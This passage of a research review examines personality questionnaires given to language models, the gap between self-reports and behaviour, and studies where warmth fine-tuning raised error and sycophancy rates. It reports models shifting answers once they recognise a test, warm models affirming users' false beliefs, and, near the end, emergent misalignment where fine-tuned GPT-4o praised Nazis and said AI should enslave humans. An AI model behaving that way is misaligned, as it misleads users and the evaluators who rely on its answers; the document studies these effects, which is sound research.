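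| Trait | One item per conversation | Twenty items per conversation | Change, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Changing only the number of questions GPT-4 received at once moved its score on every trait in the direction people generally consider desirable. The average change was 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 88th percentile.

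The shift probably occurs because several questions together make the test recognizable. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified just five items as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey, even a single item produced a shift similar to that from a batch of five.

A tendency to agree with items explains only part of the shift toward desirable scores. When all the items were reversed, so that agreement counted against extraversion or agreeableness, scores still moved in the desirable direction, by 0.54 standard deviations. Yes-saying alone would have moved them the other way. Paraphrasing the items and changing their order made little difference.

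Those models are now old, but later tests show the same tendency. In Salecha and colleagues' data, newer models shifted more than older ones, with 0.98 standard deviations for Llama 3 against 0.18 for Llama 2. In PERSIST, larger models rated themselves higher on the four desirable traits and lower on neuroticism, manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy, sometimes beyond the usual human range. Tosato and colleagues note that this may make large models look more stable than they are, because a model that nearly always answers 5 has little room to vary. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 scored 4.69 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism, against human averages of 3.55 and 3.04.

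The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes a test that partly avoids the problem. Less respectable values such as hedonism were missing from models' answers to direct questions but appeared in their answers to indirect questions about particular situations.

A favourable answer may be accurate, since developers train assistants to be patient and careful. But the batch experiment shows that the answers depend on more than the trait, so a reader who sees only a published score of 4.4 for agreeableness can't tell how much of it came from the model and how much from the test.

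### The same questions in another language

A 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science* found that the language of the prompt changes the traits chatbots show, as the journalist Viviane França (2026) reported in *Estudo revela que ChatGPT e Gemini podem ter "dupla personalidade"*. GPT-4o scored 4.74 for openness in English and 4.03 in Chinese, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 showed the opposite pattern.

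Changing the language shifts GPT-4o's openness score by 0.71 points. People's openness scores on the Big Five Inventory have a standard deviation of 0.66, so if the scales are comparable, the shift is about as large as the gap between an average person and someone who scores higher than about five-sixths of the population.

The two models' scores moved in opposite directions in Chinese, which suggests a cause specific to each model, such as the amount and kind of text it learned from in each language or the language used for most of its post-training. Translation can also affect scores, because a slightly stronger word can make an item harder to agree with, but a flawed translation would probably shift both models the same way. A general tendency for Chinese speakers to describe themselves more modestly would probably do the same, if the models had learned it from Chinese text. To separate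 these causes, researchers could translate the Chinese items back into English and see whether the scores return to their original level.

Earlier studies found related effects when models simulated people. In *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023), GPT-4 simulated Americans and South Koreans and reproduced the known differences between them on all five traits. However, its ratings were too high on average and varied too little, and the items formed the expected factors less clearly than in real samples. In *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*, 829 simulated people answered a short questionnaire in several languages. Their average extraversion was 2.21 out of 6 in Spanish and 3.25 in Turkish, while real Spanish respondents averaged 4.56.

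These results undermine any claim about "GPT-4o's openness" that doesn't specify the language. Researchers would need to compare its ordinary replies in both languages to establish whether it is less curious with Chinese-speaking users.

### Does a model have a personality to measure?

Perhaps the questionnaires fail because models have no personality traits to measure. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) list six criteria that psychologists commonly expect personality traits to meet, and review the evidence on whether models' answers to Big Five tests meet them. They conclude that models fully meet none of the six. The table gives their main doubt about each criterion and a possible reply in defense of the questionnaires.

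| A personality trait should | Main doubt | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| come from inside the individual | answers may only reflect which words are likely in the training text | Lu and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that tracks a model's persona |
| be stable over time | few studies have checked, and their results conflict | a fixed version of a model does not change between tests |
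| be consistent across situations | scores change with the prompt, the assigned persona and the conversation partner | people change with the situation too |
| distinguish individuals | most models give the same favourable profile | the models may really be similar |
| influence behaviour | self-ratings predict some behaviour but not other behaviour | prompted traits do affect the text a model writes |
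| summarise behaviour usefully | items about parties and belongings make no sense for a model | researchers can write better items |

The reply about stability over time is fairly strong, but it applies only to a fixed version of a model with fixed settings. *Personality testing of large language models* (2024) repeated its questionnaires after an interval. Llama 3 and GPT-4o answered more consistently than GPT-4 and Gemini, according to Scimex's *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?*. An update between the two tests or ordinary randomness could cause such a difference, and neither would mean that an unchanged model had drifted.

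On consistency across situations, the defender can cite Funder's point that a trait claim compares individuals with one another. Models would then have to keep the same rank order on a trait. GPT-4o, for example, would have to stay more agreeable than Gemini under every prompt, in every language and with every ordering of the questions. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 moved in opposite directions, which is the kind of result that would break such an order.

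Differences between individual models are the hardest point for a defender of the questionnaires. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* provides evidence of such differences, describing distinct and reproducible profiles for ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Advanced and Grok. But a habit of agreeing could also produce distinct and reproducible profiles, so this finding can't show that the models' traits differ until someone separates traits from bias in the same data. If the models really are as alike as their scores, as the reply in the table suggests, the questionnaire is mostly useless for choosing between them.

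A defender could also object to the standard. Zierahn and colleagues ask whether models have something equivalent to human personality, but a score could be useful even if they don't. Lenders use credit scores because they predict whether people repay, even though they aren't personality traits. On this view, the fifth criterion, influence on behaviour, matters more than the first four. Researchers can test it by comparing a model's self-ratings with what observers see and what the model does in tasks.

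Zierahn and colleagues similarly think models may have stable characteristics of their own, such as how strictly a model follows instructions, its style, and how readily it adapts to a conversation partner. Researchers can measure all of these from a model's replies without asking it to describe itself. For the user with the tablets, a score for how often a chatbot gives in to a mistaken user would be far more useful than its answer to "I value cooperation over competition".

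## Whether a model's self-description matches its behaviour

Researchers have tested whether models' self-ratings predict anything beyond the questionnaire by comparing them with users' impressions of the chatbot, the models' behaviour in psychological experiments, and observers' ratings of ordinary replies.

### 500 chatbots and their users

Zou and colleagues had each of their 500 GPT-4o chatbots rate itself on three Big Five questionnaires, whose scores correlated strongly (.85 to .88 on average). The person who talked with each chatbot rated it on the shortest questionnaire, which has 15 items. The table gives the correlation between the two sets of ratings and the average difference, on the five-point scale, between chatbots prompted to be high in the trait and those prompted to be low in it.

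| Trait | Correlation of self-ratings with users' ratings | High minus low, self-ratings | High minus low, users' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .58 | 3.37 | 2.42 |
| Neuroticism | .33 | 3.80 | 0.97 |
| Conscientiousness | .25 | 3.68 | 0.60 |
| Openness | .23 | 3.56 | 0.48 |
| Extraversion | .20 | 3.65 | 0.73 |

The mean of the five correlations is .32, a little below the .36 benchmark for people, though two features of the experiment should have pushed it well above. The prompts were extreme, and it is easier to correctly rank a very introverted and a very sociable person than two moderately sociable people. Also, as with Serapio-García's social media posts, the same adjectives were in the prompt for both the questionnaire and the conversation.

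Only 100 of the 500 chatbots had instructions about any one trait, and the correlations cover all 500, so these advantages were smaller than they might have been. Still, the self-ratings had an average standard deviation of 1.14, against about 0.7 for people. The usual formula for estimating what a correlation would be in a less varied group is

adjusted *r* = *u* × *r* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*² × *r*²)

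where *u* is the ratio of the two standard deviations, here 0.7 / 1.14 = .61. It turns .32 into about .20. That happens to be Kenny's figure for people when researchers compare each self-rating with a single observer's, as Zou and colleagues did. The chatbots' self-ratings may therefore have matched a stranger's impression about as well as people's do, but with the help of a written description that people don't get.

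The agreement also depended on the chatbot's job, though not equally for every trait. For conscientiousness, it was .47 among chatbots that helped with public-service work and −.03 among those that gave emotional support. For agreeableness, it stayed between .54 and .60. A company that checked the questionnaire's conscientiousness scores in one of these roles would have learned little about whether to trust them in the other.

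As the table shows, the prompts changed the chatbots' self-ratings far more than they changed users' ratings. Chatbots with neurotic prompts rated themselves 4.87 out of 5 for neuroticism on average, while their users gave them 2.76, which is below the middle of the scale. Perhaps GPT-4o's post-training kept it fairly calm in conversation whatever the prompt called for, while on the questionnaire it only had to turn the prompt's adjectives into numbers. Or perhaps the chatbots did show signs of worry and the users missed them. Self-other agreement can't show which explanation is right, because it compares two sets of ratings and includes no independent record of behaviour.

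Zou and colleagues also tested how well each set of ratings predicted users' satisfaction with the chatbot. Among the travel planners, users' ratings of conscientiousness correlated .76 with their ratings of the experience. The highest correlation for any of the chatbots' self-ratings, in any job, was .19. A halo effect probably inflated the .76 correlation, since the same users supplied both ratings, but that doesn't explain why the self-ratings predicted satisfaction so poorly.

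### Judging a model by its account of itself

Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff gave observers a different kind of evidence: what models wrote about themselves. Their study appeared in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026, and Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* describes it. Seven models, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, and 70 people filled in questionnaires in German, then answered open questions about their interests, their hopes for the future and how they typically behave under stress. The researchers questioned each model ten times, which gave them 70 texts from models and 70 from people. Ten people and six chatbots rated the personality of each text's author.

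The models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did, and their profiles changed little when the researchers repeated the questions. Human raters who read the self-descriptions tended to score the models higher than the people on every trait, especially emotional stability, even though they correctly identified whether the author was a person or a model 83% of the time. The chatbot raters were correct 67% of the time.

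None of this tests behaviour, because the questionnaire answers and the texts are both self-reports. A job applicant who writes in a cover letter that they stay calm under pressure, and then ticks "strongly agree" beside the same statement on a form, has only repeated the claim. If an interviewer reads the letter and rates the applicant as calm, the rating measures how convincing the letter is. Unlike the applicant, who can at least remember some bad days at work, a chatbot in a new conversation usually has no record of its earlier ones.

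Researchers could test the claim about stress by having a simulated user insist angrily on a wrong answer, then asking raters who had not seen the self-descriptions to score each model's response. They would also need more than seven models to find out whether the models that claimed the most composure showed the most.

### Card games, dilemmas and confidence

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, did measure conduct. They gave 12 post-trained models the 44-item Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, which covers self-control and persistence towards goals. They then adapted tasks that psychologists use with people, to produce five measures:

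- *Risk-taking.* In the Columbia Card Task, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earn a reward and bad ones bring a penalty, so turning over more cards is riskier.
- *Implicit bias.* The model matches words for two social groups, such as typically Black and typically White names, with words such as "good" and "bad". The more lopsided the matching, the higher the bias score.
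- *Calibration.* The model answers factual questions, half of them altered to include invented names or things, and states its confidence. A model that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time is badly calibrated.
- *Self-consistency.* The model reviews each answer and states its confidence again. A large change suggests a poor sense of what it knows.
- *Sycophancy.* The model answers a moral dilemma that has no objectively correct answer, then sees the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion in front of it. The score depends on whether it switches.

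For most pairs of traits and tasks, the researchers could predict the direction of the relationship from research on people. For example, extraverts tend to take more risks, and agreeable people tend to conform more. Each model did everything 27 times, with different combinations of system prompt, random seed and temperature (a setting for how much chance affects the choice of words).

About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 5% at the usual threshold, so the self-ratings were somewhat related to behaviour. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction found in people, so expecting more conformity from a model that described itself as agreeable, for example, would have been about as accurate as guessing.

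A few large models did better. Counting all links, significant or not, the share in the human direction was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, the largest Qwen model in the study. Only the Qwen result was reliably above 50%. But if the 12 models' results were independent, there would be about a 26% chance (1 − .975¹²) that at least one would pass that test by luck. The Qwen result therefore needed another test, which the same research group later ran.

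The study's design made links between self-ratings and behaviour hard to find. Han and colleagues mainly tested whether the same model behaved differently in runs where it rated itself higher. Those runs differed only in seeds, temperatures and general-purpose prompts. This is a little like testing whether someone gives more to charity in weeks when their agreeableness score is a tenth of a point higher. They also found that post-training reduced the variability of Big Five self-ratings by 40% in six pairs of models, which leaves even less variation for predicting behaviour.

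The second experiment dealt with this by deliberately changing the self-ratings. The researchers gave the models an agreeable persona, using three established prompting methods, and tested how well self-ratings and behaviour each predicted whether the persona was present. They used logistic regression, in which a score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds that the persona is present by *e* to the power *β*, where *β* is the coefficient. Under one prompting method, *β* was 3.95 for self-rated agreeableness, which multiplies the odds by about 52. For sycophancy, *β* was 0.03, which raises the odds by 3% and could easily be due to chance.

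The coefficients for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 across the three methods. The largest was statistically significant, but it multiplies the odds by only about 1.4. A second persona, designed to raise self-regulation, greatly increased self-rated conscientiousness and self-regulation but had no reliable effect on risk-taking.

Users in Zou's study found chatbots with agreeable prompts far more agreeable than those with disagreeable ones, so such prompts can clearly change a chatbot's manner. Han and colleagues found that an agreeable prompt does not necessarily make a model more likely to give up its answer to a moral dilemma. A later version of *The Personality Illusion*, listed for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reaches the same conclusions. It counts 18 models because it includes the six that had not yet had post-training.

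### When a questionnaire acts as an instruction

A defender of self-reports could object that Han and colleagues chose the wrong questionnaire. Broad traits predict single acts weakly in people too, as Mischel argued in 1968. People's stated intentions predict them better, and the Theory of Planned Behavior, a standard theory in social psychology, treats the intention to do a particular thing as the most direct predictor of doing it. On a Big Five item, people rate how cautious they are in general, while an intention item is more like "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully".

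Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared the two kinds of questionnaire on 11 models and four tasks much like the earlier ones. In one condition, the model did the task in the same conversation as the questionnaire, and in the other, it did the task in a new conversation without its answers. The table shows the correlations for the intention questionnaire, using its best-suited scale for the honesty task and its intention scale for the other tasks.

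| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty (calibrated confidence) | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

Excluding implicit bias, the overall correlation within a conversation was .40, close to the .47 that Kocielnik and colleagues cite for people's intentions. Big Five scores did not usefully predict behaviour even under these favourable conditions. Three of 88 correlations were significant, fewer than the roughly four expected by chance, and only one of the three was in the predicted direction.

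Much of the agreement between self-reports and behaviour came from measuring both in the same conversation. Each questionnaire described a policy, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains, and models tended to adopt the policy they had just evaluated, so the questionnaire acted as a weak instruction. For sycophancy, the models' self-reports were fairly similar with one conversation or two (a correlation of .59), but their behaviour in one condition was unrelated to their behaviour in the other (−.02). The agreement was more robust for honesty, which suggests that a model's stated attitude to confidence and its actual confidence may both come from its training.

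The implicit-bias result is odd because models that stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes consistently produced more stereotyped answers in both conditions. Kocielnik and colleagues say this fits research showing that people's efforts to suppress bias can backfire. They may be right, but choosing models by their stated intentions would still have favoured the more biased ones.

Qwen3 235B, the exception in the earlier study, had one of the strongest correlations within a conversation (.72), but this fell to −.14 across separate conversations. Its Big Five scores had predicted almost nothing even within a conversation (about .08), so its 82% doesn't seem to reflect a general ability to describe itself. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku (.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (.66) kept a clearly positive correlation across conversations. Giving the models one of 30 detailed personas made their self-reports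 more stable, but no other model reached a clearly positive correlation across conversations.

Suppose the user with the tablets asks the chatbot whether it would correct a mistaken belief about a medicine, and it says it would. That answer might make a correction more likely later in the same conversation, because it is now part of the text the chatbot is continuing. The answer is much weaker evidence about what the chatbot will do in a new conversation.

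Giving advice is closer to a model's ordinary use than playing a card game. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into 2,262 situations in which a user wants advice. Each situation had two possible actions, one consistent with the statement and one against it, and the model had to recommend one. Across 25 models, self-reports predicted the recommendations poorly. For example, models often endorsed thinking before acting but then recommended the impulsive option.

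### Questions written for language models

The mismatch could also arise because the Big Five traits summarise differences between people, and models may differ in other ways. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested this possibility with 300 new items about assistant behaviours, such as refusing, hedging, apologising and adding unrequested detail. One item is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for".

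Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Factor analysis of the 240 items that used an agreement scale produced five factors, and Contreras kept the 100 items that belonged most clearly to one of them:

- *Responsiveness*: adapting to the user, structuring replies and showing engagement.
- *Deference*: staying within the request and withholding judgement.
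- *Guardedness*: caution, and refusing ambiguous requests.
- *Boldness*: originality, confidence and strong opinions.
- *Verbosity*: disclaimers, preambles and offers to do more.

The questionnaire is excellent by the usual internal standards. The alphas were all .93 or higher, and the same factors appeared in both halves of the data. The other 60 items described a scenario and had the model choose the response it would be most likely to give. Models' scores on these items were unrelated to their scores on the agreement items about the same topics (an average correlation of −.07), which was a warning sign.

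To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user messages that gave models a chance to show the five qualities, and collected five replies to each message from every model, 2,500 in all. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies. Three LLM judges rated all 2,500, except that no judge rated models from its own developer. In the table, the reliability column gives the reliability of each model's average rating from people, and the last column gives the values in the first, corrected for noise in both measures.

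| Factor | Self-report with people's ratings | Self-report with LLM judges | People with LLM judges | Reliability of people's ratings | Self-report with people, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 | .71 |
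| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 | | |

People and LLM judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved (.51), but the models' self-descriptions barely agreed with people's ratings (.09). Measuring the models on traits borrowed from humans can't explain the weak agreement, because these factors came from the models' own answers to questions about the kind of work they do.

### Correcting for unreliable ratings

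A low correlation can mean that two things are unrelated or that someone measured them badly. Noise in a rating widens the spread of the scores without adding anything that the other measure could match, so it shrinks the correlation by a predictable amount:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Contreras estimated the reliability of people's ratings by randomly splitting each model's ratings into two halves, correlating the halves across the 25 models and applying the Spearman-Brown formula. For verbosity, the reliability was only .31, even though a typical model had 37 ratings. The self-reports had a reliability of .994, because the models gave nearly the same average answers in both halves of their runs. Even if the self-reports were perfectly accurate, the highest correlation to expect would therefore be √(.31 × .994), or about .56. Dividing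 the observed correlation of .40 by .56 gives .71.

On this estimate, models describe quite accurately how wordy they are compared with other models. That would fit the evidence from Feedback Forensics that length is among the most consistent differences in manner between models. But the correction increases the uncertainty as well as the correlation. The 95% interval around .40 runs from −.18 to .70, and dividing both ends by .56 gives −.32 to 1.25, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1.

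Self-reported verbosity correlated at only .12 with reply length, and at .35 with how often a model offered to do more. The models may be describing, with some accuracy, a habit of adding unrequested extras rather than the length of their replies.

The failure on guardedness is more informative, because people's ratings of it were the most reliable of the five and people and judges agreed about it best. The models evidently differed in how cautious they seemed, yet the correlation with self-reports was −.14, or −.18 after the correction. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself a little below average, and people rated it almost two standard deviations above.

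Contreras suggests that post-training puts more weight on caution than on brevity, so models describe themselves as careful whether or not they are. The self-ratings don't fit this explanation very well, because they ranged from 2.77 to 4.67 on a five-point scale, and some models didn't rate themselves as very cautious. Developers may differ in how they train models to talk about refusing, and this may have little connection with how often the models refuse.

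The −.14 itself is tentative. An earlier version of the study reported a positive correlation for guardedness, but Contreras found that the scoring had mixed items worded in opposite directions, and correcting the error removed the positive result. Most of the 20 messages also gave a model little reason to be cautious. On the four messages that did call for caution, the correlation was .35, although with so few ratings it was not reliably above zero. In Funder's terms, the full set of ratings may have covered too little behaviour relevant to the trait.

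### LLM judges as a standard of comparison

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use LLM judges instead. For responsiveness, models' self-reports correlated .53 with LLM judges' ratings but .18 with people's. A study that used only LLM judges would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion, that models describe their own responsiveness rather well.

Part of the difference is noise in the human ratings, but correcting for it raises .18 only to .26. Contreras attributes the rest to a standard that models share. Developers use similar post-training, which teaches models what a helpful assistant sounds like. A model that has learned this thoroughly might claim the right qualities on a questionnaire and also write in a way that other models rate highly. A person reading the same reply may care more about whether it solves the problem. The model's questionnaire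 answers and the other models' ratings would then agree because the models were trained similarly, so neither could be used to check the other.

This standard, if it exists, involves more than surface polish. When Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, the correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings rose to .67. Adding more judges wouldn't solve the problem, because they would share the standard too, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

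The statistical evidence for a shared standard is weaker than the argument for it. If one underlying quality explained all three measures, with loadings of *a* for self-reports, *b* for judges and *c* for people, self-reports would correlate with judges at *a* × *b*, and judges with people at *b* × *c*. The product of these correlations, *a* × *c* × *b*², can't be more than *a* × *c*, the correlation between self-reports and people. That correlation should therefore be at least .53 × .59, or about .31. The observed .18 is lower, which suggests that self-reports and judges have something else in common, but with 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance. A direct comparison of .53 with .18 gave a *p*-value of .042, which would not be significant after correcting for tests of five factors. On the other four factors, the LLM judges' ratings gave little or no support to the self-reports.

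How much a judge can be trusted also depends on what it has to decide. Contreras's judges agreed closely with one another about guardedness (.83) but much less about deference (.32). Their verbosity ratings were supposed to reflect unnecessary detail but came close to measuring length, correlating .87 with word count, compared with .44 for people's ratings. Taubenfeld and colleagues gave their judge the easier task of deciding which of two described actions a reply had recommended, and it matched their own reading in all 100 replies they checked. A judge that only records what a model did has less room to reward the model for sounding like a good assistant.

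### What 25 models can establish

In the comparison of self-reports with people's ratings, each model counts as one case, however many replies it wrote. With 25 cases, a correlation must reach about .40 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were .36, the benchmark for people, a study of this size would detect it only about 42% of the time. Contreras estimates that a study would need about 50 models to confirm a true correlation of .40.

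The average across the five factors is more informative than any single factor, and its 95% interval (−.07 to .18) excludes .36. The intervals for guardedness (−.49 to .16) and deference (−.54 to .23) also exclude .36, but those for responsiveness, boldness and verbosity include it. These results do not show that models lack knowledge of how responsive or bold they are.

The 25 models are also not independent cases. Three came from Anthropic and four from OpenAI, and models from one developer share training data and methods. Contreras repeated the analysis 17 times, leaving out a different developer each time, and no correlation of .20 or more changed sign. But the verbosity factor changed considerably without OpenAI's models. This matters because verbosity is the only factor on which self-reports seemed to match behaviour.

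Adding models is difficult because the number of developers is limited, and new versions of existing models add less information than new families would. Measuring behaviour more reliably is easier. By the Spearman-Brown formula, raising the reliability of the verbosity ratings from .31 to .80 would take about nine times as many ratings, or roughly 330 per model, preferably spread over many more than 20 messages. This would raise the highest observable correlation from .56 to about .89. If models' self-descriptions do track their verbosity, the correlation in such a study should be around .63, which would be clearly above zero even with the same 25 models.

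## Whether warmth, snark and other traits predict conduct elsewhere

Most users judge how wordy or guarded a chatbot is from its replies, not by asking it. Two questions about whether such traits predict behaviour elsewhere are easy to confuse. The first is whether a model's other behaviour changes when a developer changes one of its traits. The second is whether, among the models people can use, those that seem warmer or snarkier behave differently elsewhere.

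The answers could even point in opposite directions. In this invented example, three companies each release a chatbot and then consider training it to be warmer:

| | Warmth as released (1 to 7) | Errors as released | Warmth after extra training | Errors after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 3 | 20% | 4 | 27% |
| Chatbot B | 4 | 14% | 5 | 21% |
| Chatbot C | 5 | 8% | 6 | 15% |

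Making any of the chatbots warmer lowers its accuracy by 7 points, yet the warmest chatbot on the market is also the most accurate. This could easily happen if the company with the most money spent it on both manner and accuracy. The developer of Chatbot B needs to know how added warmth changes that chatbot's accuracy, which is shown in its row. Someone choosing between the three chatbots needs to compare the released versions, and the warmest would be a good choice.

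### Training five models to be warmer

Most of the good evidence is about changes within a single model. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five models to sound warmer and then checked their answers to factual questions. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions, friendliness and trustworthiness.

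To build the training data, the researchers sampled 1,617 conversations from about 100,000 that ChatGPT users had made public, balancing the sample across factual, creative, technical, advice and other requests. These conversations contained 3,667 replies. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in a warmer style, with instructions to keep its exact meaning and factual accuracy. The researchers then fine-tuned 2024 versions of the five models, GPT-4o, Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral Small and Qwen 32B, on the rewritten replies.

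The researchers tracked warmth during training by using GPT-2, an older language model, to estimate how likely each reply would be after phrases such as "My friend said" and phrases such as "The stranger said". Replies that were more likely after the first kind of phrase got higher warmth scores. Human raters also found the retrained models warmer. The warmth scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the training material and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the versions from the end of the second pass.

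Each original model and its warm version then answered questions from four standard tests. TriviaQA covers general facts, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, MedQA covers medicine, and Disinfo tests whether a model will promote conspiracy theories. The researchers used 500 questions from each of the first three tests and all 125 from Disinfo. They reworded the medical questions to sound like ones a user might ask about a brother or daughter. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers compared a sample of its grades with grades given by people.

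They also asked the same questions with an added sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the chatbot, or how much depended on the answer. In half of the conditions, the user also stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The table shows how many more errors the warm versions made.

| Questions | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
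|---|---|
| MedQA, as written | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, as written | 8.4 |
| Disinfo, as written | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA, as written | 4.9 |
| All four tests, as written | 7.4 |
| With an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| With admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| With a false belief | 11.0 |
| With a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the test, so an extra 7.4 points is a lot. Averaged over the tests, the warm models' error rates were about 60% higher than the originals'. Anger, happiness and closeness to the chatbot made no reliable difference to the gap, which suggests that sadness in particular affects it, rather than emotional language in general.

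The user with the tablets could easily end up in the last row. If they mention feeling low since the move and add that ibuprofen is surely fine with the new tablets, they have expressed both an emotion and a possibly false belief.

Only about 4 points of the 11-point gap can come from the warm models' greater readiness to agree with the user, because they made about 7 more errors per 100 questions than the original models even when the user expressed no opinion. Ibrahim and colleagues also report that the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief. If that corresponds to the 11-point gap, the original models gave wrong answers to about 28% of the questions in which the user stated a false belief.

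Warmth in a reply can make an error hard to notice. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* reports that researchers asked a model and a warmer version of it whether Adolf Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model answered that Hitler died in the Berlin bunker. The warm version invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and then claimed that declassified American documents supported the escape story.

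### The 10-to-30-point headline

The paper's abstract and the university's press release both give a larger figure, 10 to 30 percentage points more errors. This can't be a range of averages, because the average increase was below 10 points on all four tests when the questions were asked as written. The researchers don't explain how they arrived at the figure, but it probably describes the more vulnerable models in the harder conditions.

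The models differed a great deal. The paper charts the change in accuracy for three of them, with and without false beliefs and added context. The warm version of Qwen 32B lost as much as about 25 points, while GPT-4o's losses stayed below about 8. The 7.4-point average over five models is therefore a better guide to the typical effect on a plain question, while the headline result shows how bad the effect can get.

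GPT-4o was the only commercial model in the study and the least affected of the three in the chart. Larger and better-trained models may resist the effect, but the study included too few models to separate the effect of size from that of GPT-4o's other differences. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o by a different method, because OpenAI offers only its own.

### Was it the warmth?

Any retraining can damage a model, so the researchers checked whether the warm models had become worse more broadly. They did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only these common pre-release checks would have concluded that the warm models were fine.

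Length explains very little of the gap in errors between the warm replies and the originals. The warm replies averaged 734 characters and the originals 877, and each 100 fewer characters went with an error rate 0.32 points higher. The 143-character difference therefore accounts for only about half a point, and the gap was still 6.99 points after the researchers adjusted for length.

The most convincing check was to train three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the model and condition, the cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Llama 70B improved slightly overall. The cold models made reliably fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of the conditions. This suggests that retraining a model to change its manner doesn't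 by itself make it less accurate.

Some of the effect could come from altered facts in the rewritten replies rather than from warmth itself. The researchers compared a random 50 of the rewrites with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, as many as 6% of the full set, or a few hundred replies, could have contained altered facts. The cold models don't completely rule out this explanation, because a warm rewrite is probably more likely than a cold one to soften an unwelcome fact.

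If so, the result would still matter in practice, because companies that want a friendlier chatbot will often produce training material in much the same way. But it would suggest the simple remedy of checking the facts in that material more carefully.

The researchers suggest two underlying causes. In the human writing that models learn from, warmth often comes with softened truths and white lies, so a model that adopts friendlier language may also become less likely to contradict users. The people who rate replies during post-training may also reward warmth over correctness. In either case, training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's, might preserve both warmth and honesty, though nobody yet knows whether it does.

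Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a smaller and less consistent effect on accuracy than training models to be warm. But when the user stated a false belief, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B. Han and colleagues found that prompting models to be agreeable had little effect on whether they gave up their answers to moral dilemmas, but those dilemmas have no correct answers, so the result doesn't show whether such prompts make models less accurate. ChatGPT's Friendly setting may be as harmless as OpenAI's description implies, but that depends on how often it confirms false beliefs, which users can't tell from its tone.

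### Why training one behaviour can change others

Warmth and agreement are related, so it may not be surprising that training one affects the other. A more surprising case is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's conduct in areas that seem unrelated. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and a later version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

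Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a request for coding help with code that had a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The harmful answers included praise for Nazi leaders and the view that AI should enslave humans.

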